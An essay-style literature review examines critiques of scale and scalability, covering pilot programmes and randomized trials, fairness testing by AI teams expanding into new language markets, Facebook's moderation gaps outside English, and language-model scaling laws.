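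Moats and Ganguly also held a small discussion with teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts. They asked ChatGPT to write quiz questions and expected its Western examples to be the problem, but the teacher who answered didn't mind a sentence about a quick brown fox. Another teacher worried that if ChatGPT produced similar quizzes across the country, students would learn to predict the questions.

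A small, open-ended conversation revealed a problem that arises only when a great many teachers use the same system. A vote on abstract principles would probably have missed it, though a survey that asked 500 teachers what worried them might well have found it. Moats and Ganguly suggest collecting problems and experiences from larger groups. But OpenAI had no obligation to act on the results, however many people took part. Marci Harris, who works on technology for civic participation, called such non-binding exercises market research.

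### Spreading without a centre

Some researchers prefer not to use the word "scaling" for good projects that spread. In *Processes of proliferation*, Lampinen, Light and colleagues (2022) instead propose "proliferation", which concerns how something starts and then travels, perhaps in unexpected ways. They developed the idea from three pairs of community initiatives in Europe. For instance, a tool library in one town might inspire people in the next to lend each other toys, with nobody in charge of both.

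They contrast this with scaling, which they define as using digital networks "in a monocultural way" to capture ever more participants. This definition makes scaling monocultural from the start, so a network that grew to 50 million people and stayed varied would not count as scaling. Their description of how projects spread is more useful, and it fits the Greek workshop that adapts and republishes designs for farm tools.

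In *Spatial tensions in CSCW* (2023), Lampinen, Rossitto and colleagues connect proliferation with federated social media, in which many independent servers exchange posts but set their own rules. They also mention subsidiarity, the principle of making each decision at the most local level that can handle it. On a federated network, an Australian server could allow a word that an American one removes. But someone abused by a user on another server may have to complain to volunteers she has never heard of, and every server needs to deal with child abuse images, whatever its local customs.

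### Pilots that stand for the world

Pfotenhauer and colleagues studied the pursuit of scalability beyond technology companies. They compared Uber, an innovation campus in Berlin, and experiments in development economics. In all three they found what they call solutionism, experimentalism and future-oriented valuation.

Solutionism means describing a problem so that it fits a solution one already has. A city with bad transport may have too few buses, too many private cars, or drivers and passengers who can't find each other. An app solves only the last of these, so a company that sells an app has reason to describe the problem that way.

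Experimentalism is the assumption that people can show locally that a solution works and then apply it everywhere. The EUREF campus opened in Berlin in 2008 as a model of a climate-neutral city, and more than 150 companies and start-ups eventually worked there on projects such as local electricity grids and charging stations. It stood on fenced private land, and some residents called it a "UFO". The companies there could avoid some of the rules that applied in the streets outside, which made it easier to test new equipment but harder to know what the results meant for the rest of Berlin.

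Pfotenhauer and colleagues use "future-oriented valuation" to mean judging a project by what it may become once it has spread. In their account, the EUREF campus was supposed to demonstrate an energy system but fell short of transforming Berlin's energy supply. Foreign delegations kept visiting anyway, and the campus spread more successfully than the energy system as other regions copied it to attract companies.

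The third site is the work of the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers test anti-poverty programmes with randomized trials. They give a programme to people or villages chosen at random and compare the results with those of others who did not receive it. J-PAL reports that programmes its researchers tested have since reached more than 400 million people.

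Pfotenhauer and colleagues think this approach favours small, separate problems with cheap remedies. For example, a trial in the Delhi area found that treating young children for worms improved their participation in school. Pfotenhauer and colleagues call such gains important, but they argue that pills don't address the shortage of teachers and school buildings, or trade agreements. They also repeat a more technical objection, that a finding can't both depend on its local context and hold everywhere.

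They chose the three sites to illustrate an argument and didn't count how often pilots succeed or fail when expanded. They don't oppose growth as such, but they end by advising readers to be suspicious wherever people make scaling look easy.

### What happened when programmes grew

Economists have tested that suspicion with randomized trials. A trial in western Kenya had found that pupils learned more from teachers on short, renewable contracts than from civil servants, who earned far more. The Kenyan government then decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers. Tessa Bold and colleagues built a new experiment into the national programme and described it in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018). Some schools got a contract teacher through World Vision, an international charity. Others got one through the government on an identical contract, and a third group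 got none.

The charity's teachers raised test scores, while the government's had no effect. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues point to delays and political opposition. The national teachers' union fought the contracts, and the government's teachers could reasonably hope for permanent jobs however their pupils did. So although their contracts had the same wording as the charity's, they had less reason to worry about renewal.

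This supports Pfotenhauer and colleagues' point and makes it more specific. The charity's version worked in schools spread across Kenya. The change of institution mattered most, and an official who worried only about whether results from one region would hold in another would have missed it.

A second body of evidence concerns nudges, small changes to things like letters and forms that encourage people to do something without paying or forcing them. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges from academic journals with the full record of two American units that design nudges for governments. The units had run 126 trials on more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

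DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication accounts for about 70 percent of the 7.3-point gap between the effects of nudges in published academic trials and in government trials. Journals prefer striking results, which small trials often produce by luck. By that estimate, about 5 points of the gap don't reflect a real difference in how well nudges work. Most of the rest came from differences in the kinds of nudges each group had tried. The gap is therefore weak evidence that nudges lose most of their power when governments use them widely.

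Someone who read the journals might expect a reworded letter sent to a million people to bring 87,000 more responses. The estimate based on the units' average is 14,000. That is a much smaller gain, but if the government was going to send the letter anyway, 14,000 more responses are still well worth the cost of rewriting it.

Successful trials also spread less readily than talk of a scaling obsession suggests. DellaVigna, Linos and Woojin Kim later followed up on 73 trials in 30 American cities and found that the cities had adopted the tested nudges in only 27 percent of cases. The strength of the evidence had little effect on adoption. Cities were much more likely to adopt a nudge that changed a letter they already sent than one that required a new letter.

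### The case for large numbers

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams criticized the preference for small projects in *Inventing the Future* (2015), before most of these papers appeared. They called the habit of trusting whatever is local, immediate and face to face "folk politics", and said it was common on the political left. They see some value in local action but argue that it can't deal with climate change or international finance, because the causes and the people who would have to cooperate are spread across the world. Bed-Stuy Strong illustrates this limit, since it could take groceries to a sick neighbour but could not develop a vaccine or pay unemployment benefits to millions of people.

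Some cheap, standard products have done a great deal of good. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that malaria control had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, and that insecticide-treated bed nets accounted for 68 percent of these. The figure comes from a statistical model, but even half of it would be remarkable for such a simple product. Manufacturers made the nets in large numbers, and health workers gave most of them away.

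Mosquito nets suit mass provision because the need for them varies little from person to person, such as between a farmer and a teacher. People differ far more over what counts as an insult, which is one reason a rule about hate speech works less well across different groups than a net does.

In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, the planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2021) argues that large projects succeed when people build them quickly from small, repeatable modules. He helped to plan a programme in Nepal that built 20,000 schools and classrooms in the 1990s and 2000s. The planners chose among three basic designs for each village according to the slope of the mountain. They had seen villagers neglect buildings they'd had no part in, so they used local labour and involved each community in decisions and upkeep instead of hiring contractors to deliver finished schools. The programme had reached all 75 of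 Nepal's districts by 2004, years ahead of schedule.

Flyvbjerg explains that builders learn from each module and that each one is useful as soon as it is finished. A village can open its school while the next village is still building its own. He contrasts this with Monju, an experimental nuclear reactor in Japan. Construction began in 1986, and a fire shut the reactor down within months of its inauguration in 1995. The Japanese government gave up on it in 2016, after spending $12 billion. The reactor is said to have supplied electricity for one hour.

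Flyvbjerg chose clear cases, and he worked on the Nepal project himself, although he cites independent evaluations that are also favorable. Planners can't always build in modules, because some projects, such as dams, are useless until they are complete. Flyvbjerg criticizes blitzscaling for pursuing speed while neglecting the modules that make speed safe.

The schools in Nepal complicate Hanna and Park's argument, which contrasts standard units with relationships between particular people. The planners standardized the walls and roofs and left much of the rest to the villagers. Enrolment rose, especially among girls, and having a building nearby could have contributed. But how much the children learned depended on their teachers, who can't be standardized in the same way, and the Kenyan experiment shows how badly teaching can go even when the contracts are identical.

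### Which criticisms survive

The case against size itself is weak. Mosquito nets and school breakfasts have reached millions of people without obvious harm, and Seaver's work gives no reason to think that a large service must be careless.

Critics have a stronger case when they object that growing companies leave work for others to do. Blackwell's participants gave the further example of Meta, which relies on more than 400 organizations in 113 countries, called Trusted Partners, to report dangerous posts that its own systems miss. One participant with an activist background described reporting death threats and rape threats that would otherwise have stayed up, and called this "free labor". Meta chose this arrangement and was not forced into it by its size, since it could afford to pay for the work.

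It is harder to judge the claim that a preference for scalable solutions narrows the problems anyone works on. Pfotenhauer and colleagues make it sound likely, and the concentration of venture capital in software is consistent with it. But donors who paid for deworming pills might otherwise have paid for teachers, or for nothing. A researcher could find out more by tracking proposals that a foundation rejected because they wouldn't scale, but none of these critics did.

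Pfotenhauer and colleagues also object that the people in large experiments seldom have a say in them. Facebook, for example, once altered what 689,003 users saw, without telling them, to learn whether cheerful or gloomy posts would affect what they wrote. The company could have asked all of them for consent on screen, since it was already changing what each of them saw there.

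## AI teams under pressure to enter new markets, 2021 to 2022

Most of these critics wrote about products already in use, but Madaio and colleagues, who brought the idea of scalar thinking into research on AI fairness, studied people who were still building AI systems. The researchers asked how teams find out whether a system will treat people fairly, and what makes that difficult.

### A planning exercise for ten teams

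The researchers recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, which they agreed not to name. The teams worked on products such as text prediction, chatbots, meeting summaries and fraud detection. A manager from each team gave a 30- to 60-minute interview. Seven of the teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops by video call, where each planned a fairness test of its own product.

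The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged each team to keep planning in between. None of the teams had discussed the subject again by the second workshop. They may simply have been busy, but they had volunteered for a study of fairness.

The test was a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) explain the need for it with an extreme case. If a test set contains 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B, and a system gets every group A example right and every group B example wrong, its overall accuracy is 90 percent even though it is useless to group B.

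Real gaps in performance between groups are usually smaller and harder to measure. Suppose a team tests a text prediction program on 980 sentences by American writers and 20 by Kenyan writers, and judges the suggestions acceptable for 931 of the American sentences and 12 of the Kenyan ones. The overall score is 94 percent, but the American score is 95 percent and the Kenyan score is 60 percent. With only 20 sentences, the true Kenyan rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 percent. The team would need about 500 Kenyan sentences to estimate the rate to within four or five points.

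Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Barocas and colleagues describe Gender Shades, a study of software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The software made more errors for women with darker skin than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so testing by gender or skin tone alone would have understated the problem.

### What the teams lacked

The teams first had to decide what good performance meant. A manager on a text prediction team said the company usually judged features by how often people used them, but that "usage is not a success metric". People may accept a mediocre suggestion because it saves them typing. The fraud detection team's customers were companies that ran money-transfer platforms, and a technical manager said the customer decided which measure was best. The people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag had no part in that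 decision.

Participants wanted to consult the people their systems would affect and experts on the places where those people lived. But their companies mostly talked to customers and users, often only to get feedback on a product. Madaio and colleagues report that many participants were releasing systems in places where they had no process for consulting anyone else. A product manager on a text summarization team said that "the gas pedal is to the metal" and that they were adding languages and regions all at once.

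Participants on every team, whatever kind of product they worked on, said they felt pressure to expand to new places. The researchers didn't measure this pressure or compare it between teams, and the phrase about the gas pedal, which they repeat several times, comes from that one manager.

To compare groups, teams also needed to know who belonged to which, but privacy rules often kept them from collecting that information. Several teams had therefore used data from their own colleagues or were considering it. Data from employees can reveal some faults, for example if a speech recognizer works badly for women generally, but it is much less useful for finding out how well a product works for people the company seldom hires. One participant said that such data would come from "people who type like us, talk like us".

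Each team identified more people at risk than it could study, so it had to choose. Participants suggested starting with the most severe harms, the easiest problems to fix, the problems most likely to embarrass the company, or the most valuable customers. One participant noted that poor predictions for speakers of British English could be fixed quickly, although these speakers are not a neglected group.

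Fear of bad publicity could also favour less powerful groups. One participant thought that poor service for speakers of African American English would damage the company's reputation more than poor service for British speakers would, and would also do more harm. But that fear only helps groups whose complaints reach journalists or spread on social media.

The managers of several teams also wanted evidence of unfair performance before paying for a fairness test, but the teams needed the test to get that evidence.

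### One tier 3 language

Participants on almost every team said their companies used market tiers to decide where to release products first. The text prediction manager described starting with English in the United States and Canada, then moving through tier 1, tier 2 and tier 3 languages, mostly according to business opportunity. A company could learn from each release before starting the next, but Madaio and colleagues found that the releases didn't appear to depend on the results of fairness tests.

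A software company might put Swahili in tier 3, for example. Swahili has about 100 million speakers, according to *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), but many of them live in countries where the company earns little. The company would release its text prediction program in English in the first year and in Swahili in the third.

Nobody on the team speaks Swahili, so the manager asks for volunteers elsewhere in the company and finds eight, seven of them from Nairobi. They like the program's suggestions. But Tanzanian researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate favoured Sheng, a Kenyan mixture of Swahili and English, over standard Tanzanian Swahili, and testers from Nairobi could easily miss a fault like that. The manager asks for money to hire testers in Tanzania, but her vice president wants to see evidence of a problem first. She has none, and the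 company releases the program without the extra testing.

The text prediction manager in the study worried about this kind of delay. If a feature makes people more productive and it reaches a tier 3 language two years late, the manager said, the "opportunity gap will keep widening and widening". The table uses invented figures to show when that would happen, giving the total hours by which a Swahili speaker has fallen behind an English speaker. In this example, the program saves an English speaker 10 minutes a day, or 40 hours over a working year, and an untested Swahili version saves 4 minutes a day, or 16 hours a year.

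| End of year | Swahili version works as well as English | Works badly, repaired after one year | Works badly, never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 104 | 104 |
| 4 | 80 | 104 | 128 |
| 5 | 80 | 104 | 152 |

If the only problem is a delay, the Swahili speaker ends up 80 hours behind, and the gap then stops growing. The gap keeps growing if the later version is also worse, or if every new feature arrives two years late. The manager's warning is therefore strongest when a company both releases late and tests poorly.

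Testing takes time too. If the company spent the first half of the third year testing and repairing the Swahili version and released it in July, the gap would end up at 100 hours, slightly less than if it had released the bad version in January and repaired it a year later. So testing before release needn't leave users much worse off. That conclusion would change if the company could repair the program within a month of release.

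All of this assumes that the product is useful, a reservation Madaio and colleagues also make. People who would have liked a text prediction program lose out when it is late, but the later a fraud detector arrives, the better for people whose payments it would wrongly block.

### From contexts to the portability trap

Madaio and colleagues draw a broader argument from the interviews, starting with the ambiguity of the word "context". The text prediction manager said that "market doesn't mean language". A company that ranks Kenya and Tanzania by revenue may put them in different tiers, while its language team builds one Swahili model for both. The number of contexts the system has entered therefore depends on whether the company counts markets or languages.

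They then ask how much a fairness test can reveal if the team that designs it knows little about the place. A team has to know which groups people there look down on or exclude before it can compare how the system treats them. Race and gender matter in many countries, but a team in Seattle might not think of caste in India, and caste wouldn't appear in its employees' data.

For these reasons, they propose that companies make consultation a requirement as important as technical feasibility. They borrow Tsing's idea of nonscalability and suggest that development should change when a system enters a new place. Teams might collect new data, retrain the model and involve the people it affects, including in discussions of whether the system should exist.

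A company could adopt this proposal and keep growing, since it could follow the same consultation procedure in every new country. The practical disagreement is over whether the people consulted could change or stop the product, and how much the company would pay to find out what they wanted.

The proposal also responds to the portability trap, which Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) define in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* as failing to understand how a solution built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. They trace the trap partly to how programmers learn to value reusable code. Machine learning encourages this by grouping problems by type of prediction, so the same method for dividing people into two classes can be used to predict who will commit another crime, fail to repay a loan or be a bad employee.

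The mathematics may be the same in hiring and in court, but the mistakes have different consequences. If a program that screens job applications wrongly lets someone through, the employer loses an hour on an interview, whereas a defendant whom a court's program wrongly rates as dangerous may stay in jail. A fairness rule that balances false positives and false negatives sensibly for employers could be a poor rule for judges.

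Selbst and colleagues add that two courts in the same country can differ enough to cause problems. Programmers' methods for adapting a model to new data represent the new setting only as a change in the statistics. These methods can account for a court that sees more burglary cases, but not for a judge who ignores the program's advice, unless someone finds that out and includes it in the design.

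Selbst and colleagues conclude that a system designed properly for one social setting is not portable to another. That seems right for the parts that embody decisions about fairness, but other parts, such as the code that stores records, can move between courts without harm. Researchers can measure how well whole systems perform after a move.

### Facebook outside English

Madaio and colleagues illustrate how serious the consequences can be by citing reporting on Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. According to their summary, the documents showed that Facebook's software missed a disproportionate amount of hate speech in languages other than English.

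People were then posting on Facebook in more than 160 languages, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The company said it used AI to look for hate speech in more than 50 of them. In 2020 it had no such software for Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages, although it had classed the country as at high risk of violence. A war began there that November. In October 2021, Reuters found posts in Amharic that called ethnic groups the enemy and threatened them with death. Facebook said it had software for both languages by then.

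Facebook also removed too many Arabic posts. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes an internal report which found that moderators had flagged harmless Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77 percent of the posts they flagged were harmless, not that they flagged 77 percent of all harmless posts, which would have removed most of the site's Arabic content. Facebook also found that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong.

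Facebook employees wrote that much anti-Muslim content in India went unflagged because the company lacked classifiers, programs that sort posts into types, for Hindi and Bengali. Facebook disputed this, saying it had added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and for Bengali in 2020. Both statements could be true if the employees meant other classifiers, such as those for incitement to violence, which Facebook didn't add for those languages until 2021.

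Platformer's *The tier list* reported that Facebook also sorted countries into tiers at the end of 2019, based on how much protection it would give their elections. Brazil, India and the United States were in tier zero and got "war rooms" with continuous monitoring. Most of the world was in tier three, where staff would review election material only if moderators passed it on. Miranda Sissons, the company's director of human rights policy, defended the ranking as consistent with United Nations guidance on weighing the scale and severity of harm. Facebook told Reuters that it decided where to use AI based on the size of the market and the risk in the country.

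So revenue was not the only consideration. The complaints about Hindi also show that a high rank didn't guarantee good software. Employees wrote that it typically took a year to build a hate speech classifier and improve enforcement after a country became a priority, so a company that waits for signs of violence before it starts will often finish too late.

The text prediction manager in the study worried that speakers of tier 3 languages had to wait for the product. In Ethiopia, Facebook had released its product long before the software to police it, so people got the risks without the protection. Releasing products sooner would help the speakers who were waiting, but it would make problems like the one in Ethiopia worse.

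Money was clearly part of the problem. According to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), the Atlantic article that Madaio and colleagues cite reported that 13 percent of the staff hours Facebook spent on moderating misinformation went to countries outside the United States. Those countries had 90 percent of its users. Facebook therefore spent about 60 times as many hours per American user as per user elsewhere. The figure covers misinformation and not hate speech, but few differences in need could justify a ratio that large.

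### Following the citation to investors

Madaio and colleagues connect the pressure to expand with venture capital. Citing Hanna and Park, they write that the discourses they describe are part of larger forces under which scalability is valued "as a precursor to venture capital investment".

Hanna and Park wrote that investors look for startups designed to grow quickly. They support this with Paul Graham's essay on startups and a remark by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, that engineers must design applications "with scaling in mind". Graham funded startups, so his essay is good evidence of what one investor wanted. Vogels was giving engineering advice in 2006, nine years after Amazon went public. Neither source contains data on how investors choose companies or what they ask of them after investing.

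The claim about investors' preferences is probably true, given the arithmetic of a venture fund and studies of venture-backed companies, but these two sources are much weaker evidence for it. Madaio and colleagues observed no investors and don't report whether any of the three companies had venture funding. The participants talked about vice presidents, customers and market share. Managers at a large publicly traded company may push into new markets because of sales targets or competitors, even if no venture capitalist is involved.

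The study also does not establish whether scalar thinking makes companies expand. Interviewees used the language of scale, as when the text prediction manager finished describing the tiers with "And then we scale." But the interviews also show that companies chose markets largely for business reasons, and a company that never used the word "scale" might have chosen the same ones. To separate the effect of scalar thinking from that of business reasons, a researcher would have to attend the meetings where managers choose markets, or find companies that have similar opportunities but talk about growth differently.

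The findings about testing don't depend on whether the pressure to enter new markets comes from an investor, a sales director or a team's own ambition. A team with no way to consult Tanzanians has the same difficulty in each case.

### The study's limits and later evidence

Madaio and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small and that they could not describe the companies because of anonymity. Six of the seven teams in the workshops built language technologies. The researchers lived in the United States and mostly worked in industry, and they found participants through direct emails and message boards about AI fairness. They call for larger studies, longer observation, and research on teams whose companies require fairness tests.

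People who read message boards about fairness probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do, so other teams may do less testing than these did. The volunteers may also have been quicker to notice and object to commercial pressure. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of obstacles teams meet than of how common those obstacles are.

Later interviews support the finding about markets. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 experts on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, four of whom had worked for Meta, TikTok or OpenAI. A former Meta employee said that the trust and safety team "prioritized the US" and attributed this to the company's revenue from Western markets.

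They also found obstacles that a bigger budget alone wouldn't remove. Software that reduces words to their roots, for example, can turn a Tamil word common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout". Language also changes, so a filter tested only once, before release, can miss new phrases. A Tanzanian professor recalled that people spreading hatred around the Kenyan election of 2007 used the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots"), but by 2022 they had switched to a phrase from a popular song.

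Companies that aren't expanding abroad also face commercial pressure. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries and found that fairness often came after deadlines, performance and missing features. This somewhat weakens the link with geographic scale, because a team serving a single market may also skip fairness tests to meet a tight deadline.

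Some teams do make time for local testing. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) reports that the developers of FarmerChat, an advice service for farmers, checked each new speech recognition model against transcripts and chose the best one for each language. They found usable models for many of India's major languages but had a harder time in Ethiopia, so the same procedure took more human effort there.

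European Union law now requires companies to publish figures that allow a check that doesn't rely on interviews. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. Relative to content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55 percent as many moderators as English on YouTube, but only 7.5 percent as many on Twitter. The languages are the same on both platforms, so the companies' choices clearly matter. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that Twitter's reported staff in 2023 could have reviewed about 25 percent of hateful posts in German but 1 percent in Spanish. Spanish has several times as many speakers as German, so the number of speakers doesn't explain the difference. Germany is a rich market and has strict laws on online speech,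 but these figures can't show which mattered more.

Researchers have also become more cautious about disaggregated evaluation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect existing inequality. Suppose a hospital uses past spending to predict which patients need extra care, and one group has long received less treatment than it needed. A model could predict spending equally well for both groups and still direct care away from the undertreated group. A team that finally got the money for a disaggregated evaluation would approve this model unless someone knew the group's history and asked what the spending figures left out.

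## Larger models and the money behind them, 2020 to 2026

The managers whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed used "scale" to mean more languages and markets, but people who build language models often use it to mean the size of the model itself. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each prediction from its parameters, numbers that engineers adjust by training the model on text. Scaling a model in this sense means giving it more parameters, training text and computing power.

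Dhaliwal (2026), in *A few notes on the scalar foundations of foundation models*, observes that the public knows the size of models only through parameter counts. These counts don't show how widely a model is used, since a tiny model may run on every phone in a country and one with hundreds of billions of parameters may have no users. "AI at scale" can mean either large models or wide use, and some investors now write as if one leads to the other.

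### The scaling law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave this kind of scale a formula. The group, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. For models with plenty of text to learn from, the loss followed a simple rule:

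L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 88 trillion. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16 percent. The table applies the formula to three model sizes, the last two larger than any that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
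| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 20% |

The second tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by slightly less than the first but raises the probability by slightly more. It also requires adding ten times as many parameters. The exponent for computing power is even smaller, about 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

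Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. Engineers could therefore expect to improve a model by enlarging it without redesigning it, which is close to what Tsing means by scalability.

### A costly correction

Alongside the formula, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that anyone with ten times the computing power make a model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers followed this advice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

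Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, each by about 3.2 times when the computing budget grows tenfold. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and cost less to run.

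"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced the difference partly to how Kaplan's group had trained its models. Engineers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as training goes on. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for these adjustments regardless of how long training lasted, which distorted the comparison between short and long training. The group also used smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

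This episode is some of the better evidence that a belief about scale can change what companies do. The developers spent heavily on parameters when more text would have produced better, cheaper models. Profit alone doesn't explain that choice, though a wish to announce the largest model may have contributed.

Later studies have mostly supported equal growth. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes several replications, one of which found that models need less text when the text is better. The small exponent for computing power has also held up. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the research and found values near 0.05 in nearly all studies that fitted the simplest kind of formula. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also includes a minimum loss above zero, which no model can go below because text is partly unpredictable.

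Nobody has derived these formulas from a general theory that would guarantee they hold for larger models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experiments can produce different slopes.

### One score for many communities

A scaling law predicts a score, and people may disagree about whether a higher score means a better system. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that this disagreement becomes more likely as systems grow. Any test of a model depends on the particular people who wrote the text or judged the answers. As a company gathers more data and users, they come from more communities, some of which want incompatible things, so a single score is more likely to misrepresent quality for somebody.

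Diaz and Madaio are concerned with cases in which groups need different measures. Suppose a company scores a writing assistant by the share of its letters that are direct, and a larger model raises that share from 60 to 90 percent. If 900,000 of its million users like direct letters and 100,000 find them rude, the share of letters that suit the user rises from 60 to 90 percent for the majority and falls from 40 to 10 percent for the minority. A disaggregated evaluation, which measures directness separately for each group, would not reveal this, because both groups now receive direct letters 90 percent of the time.

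The example also suggests an answer to them. A language model can write a direct letter for one person and an elaborate one for another, so the company might solve the problem by letting users choose. That won't work when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether a platform removes a post. It also won't help people who don't know the choice exists, or whose preferences the developers never learned about.

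Diaz and Madaio compare communities with languages. When a model of fixed size learns many languages, they compete for its parameters, and performance tends to suffer most in those with little text. But if limited capacity causes the problem, a larger model should ease it. They acknowledge that researchers have found remedies for languages, but say these require a known list of languages and a measure for each. Nobody has such a list for communities, which overlap and change.

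Diaz and Madaio's evidence supports some steps of their argument better than others. International surveys show that values differ. In one, millions of people in 233 countries and territories gave varying answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Diaz and Madaio also cite studies in which larger models produced more toxic text or less truthful answers. These studies show that size can make a model worse, but they provide little evidence about conflicting values, since most communities presumably want truthful answers. A direct test would score models of increasing size on measures that different communities had chosen. Diaz and Madaio propose similar research but don't carry it out.

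The argument does not disprove the 2020 formula. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on a fixed collection of text, which didn't gain new communities as the models grew. They also found that loss on other collections, such as books and English Wikipedia, fell roughly in step with loss on that text. These results don't show that a larger model is better for everyone. Diaz and Madaio concede too much when they call the improvement from added data "superlinear", since by Kaplan's formula each additional token helps less than the one before.

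### When a small model is enough

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker dispute the claims that scale drives improvements in performance and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They also argue that the pursuit of larger models uses too many resources, diverts research from useful problems and concentrates power in a few companies.

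Their best examples come from medicine. One study tried to predict how epilepsy patients would fare and found no difference in accuracy between deep learning and logistic regression, a statistical method that runs on any laptop. A well-known study of electronic health records reported results from deep learning, but its appendices show that logistic regression did equally well. For data in tables, the kind most businesses keep, decision-tree methods often predict better than neural networks and run faster.

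They also compared performance with size or running time on six kinds of task and found that the gains levelled off. Models of similar size differed as much as models of different sizes did. Such comparisons help someone choose a model for one of those tasks, but they are a weaker guide to what larger models might do on harder tasks, because a test on which models already score well leaves little room for improvement.

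Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of computing used. In 2012 AlexNet, an image classifier, showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers then trained larger models on more chips, rather than doing the same work for less money.

Varoquaux and colleagues think that research customs reinforce the trend. Reviewers ask for experiments on large models, which few universities can afford, so academics turn to companies for computing power. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes a similar loop of benchmarks, financial incentives and exaggerated claims, and suggests that the term "foundation model" helped present large models as the most important kind of AI.

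Varoquaux and colleagues do not argue that scale is useless, and some policy advisers have adopted this moderate position. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues advise public bodies to define the task, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that is good enough. They also propose a cap on total consumption, so that cheaper models don't just lead to more use. They acknowledge using Claude and Perplexity, two general-purpose AI products, to help prepare the paper. That is consistent with their advice if no smaller system would have been good enough, but it also shows why people keep large models available for work they can't specify in advance.

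### What the gains of 2025 and 2026 change

Early in 2025, *Position* (2025) argued that developers had already used most of the good public text on the web and that scaling was approaching its practical limits. Capabilities still kept improving, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

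A small scaling exponent can still accompany a large gain in ability, because errors compound over a long task. In a 100-step proof where any mistake is fatal, a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes the proof about 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 37 percent of the time. For this reason, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) is more convincing about the growing resources needed to lower loss than it would be as a forecast of what models can do.

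Larger parameter counts may not be responsible for these gains, because developers also improved their training methods and let models compute for longer before answering. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts that additional computation as a form of scaling, but leaves open whether more scaling of every kind will be enough for further leaps. Ravindran and colleagues note that developers mostly keep the parameter counts of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't easily separate the effect of size from that of other changes.

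The gains weaken the broad claim by Varoquaux and colleagues that scale doesn't drive performance, since simple methods such as logistic regression can't prove theorems. Their narrower claim, that simple methods are enough for some tasks, still holds. A hospital that could predict an outcome with a simple method in 2024 can still do so, and it usually costs less than using a large model.

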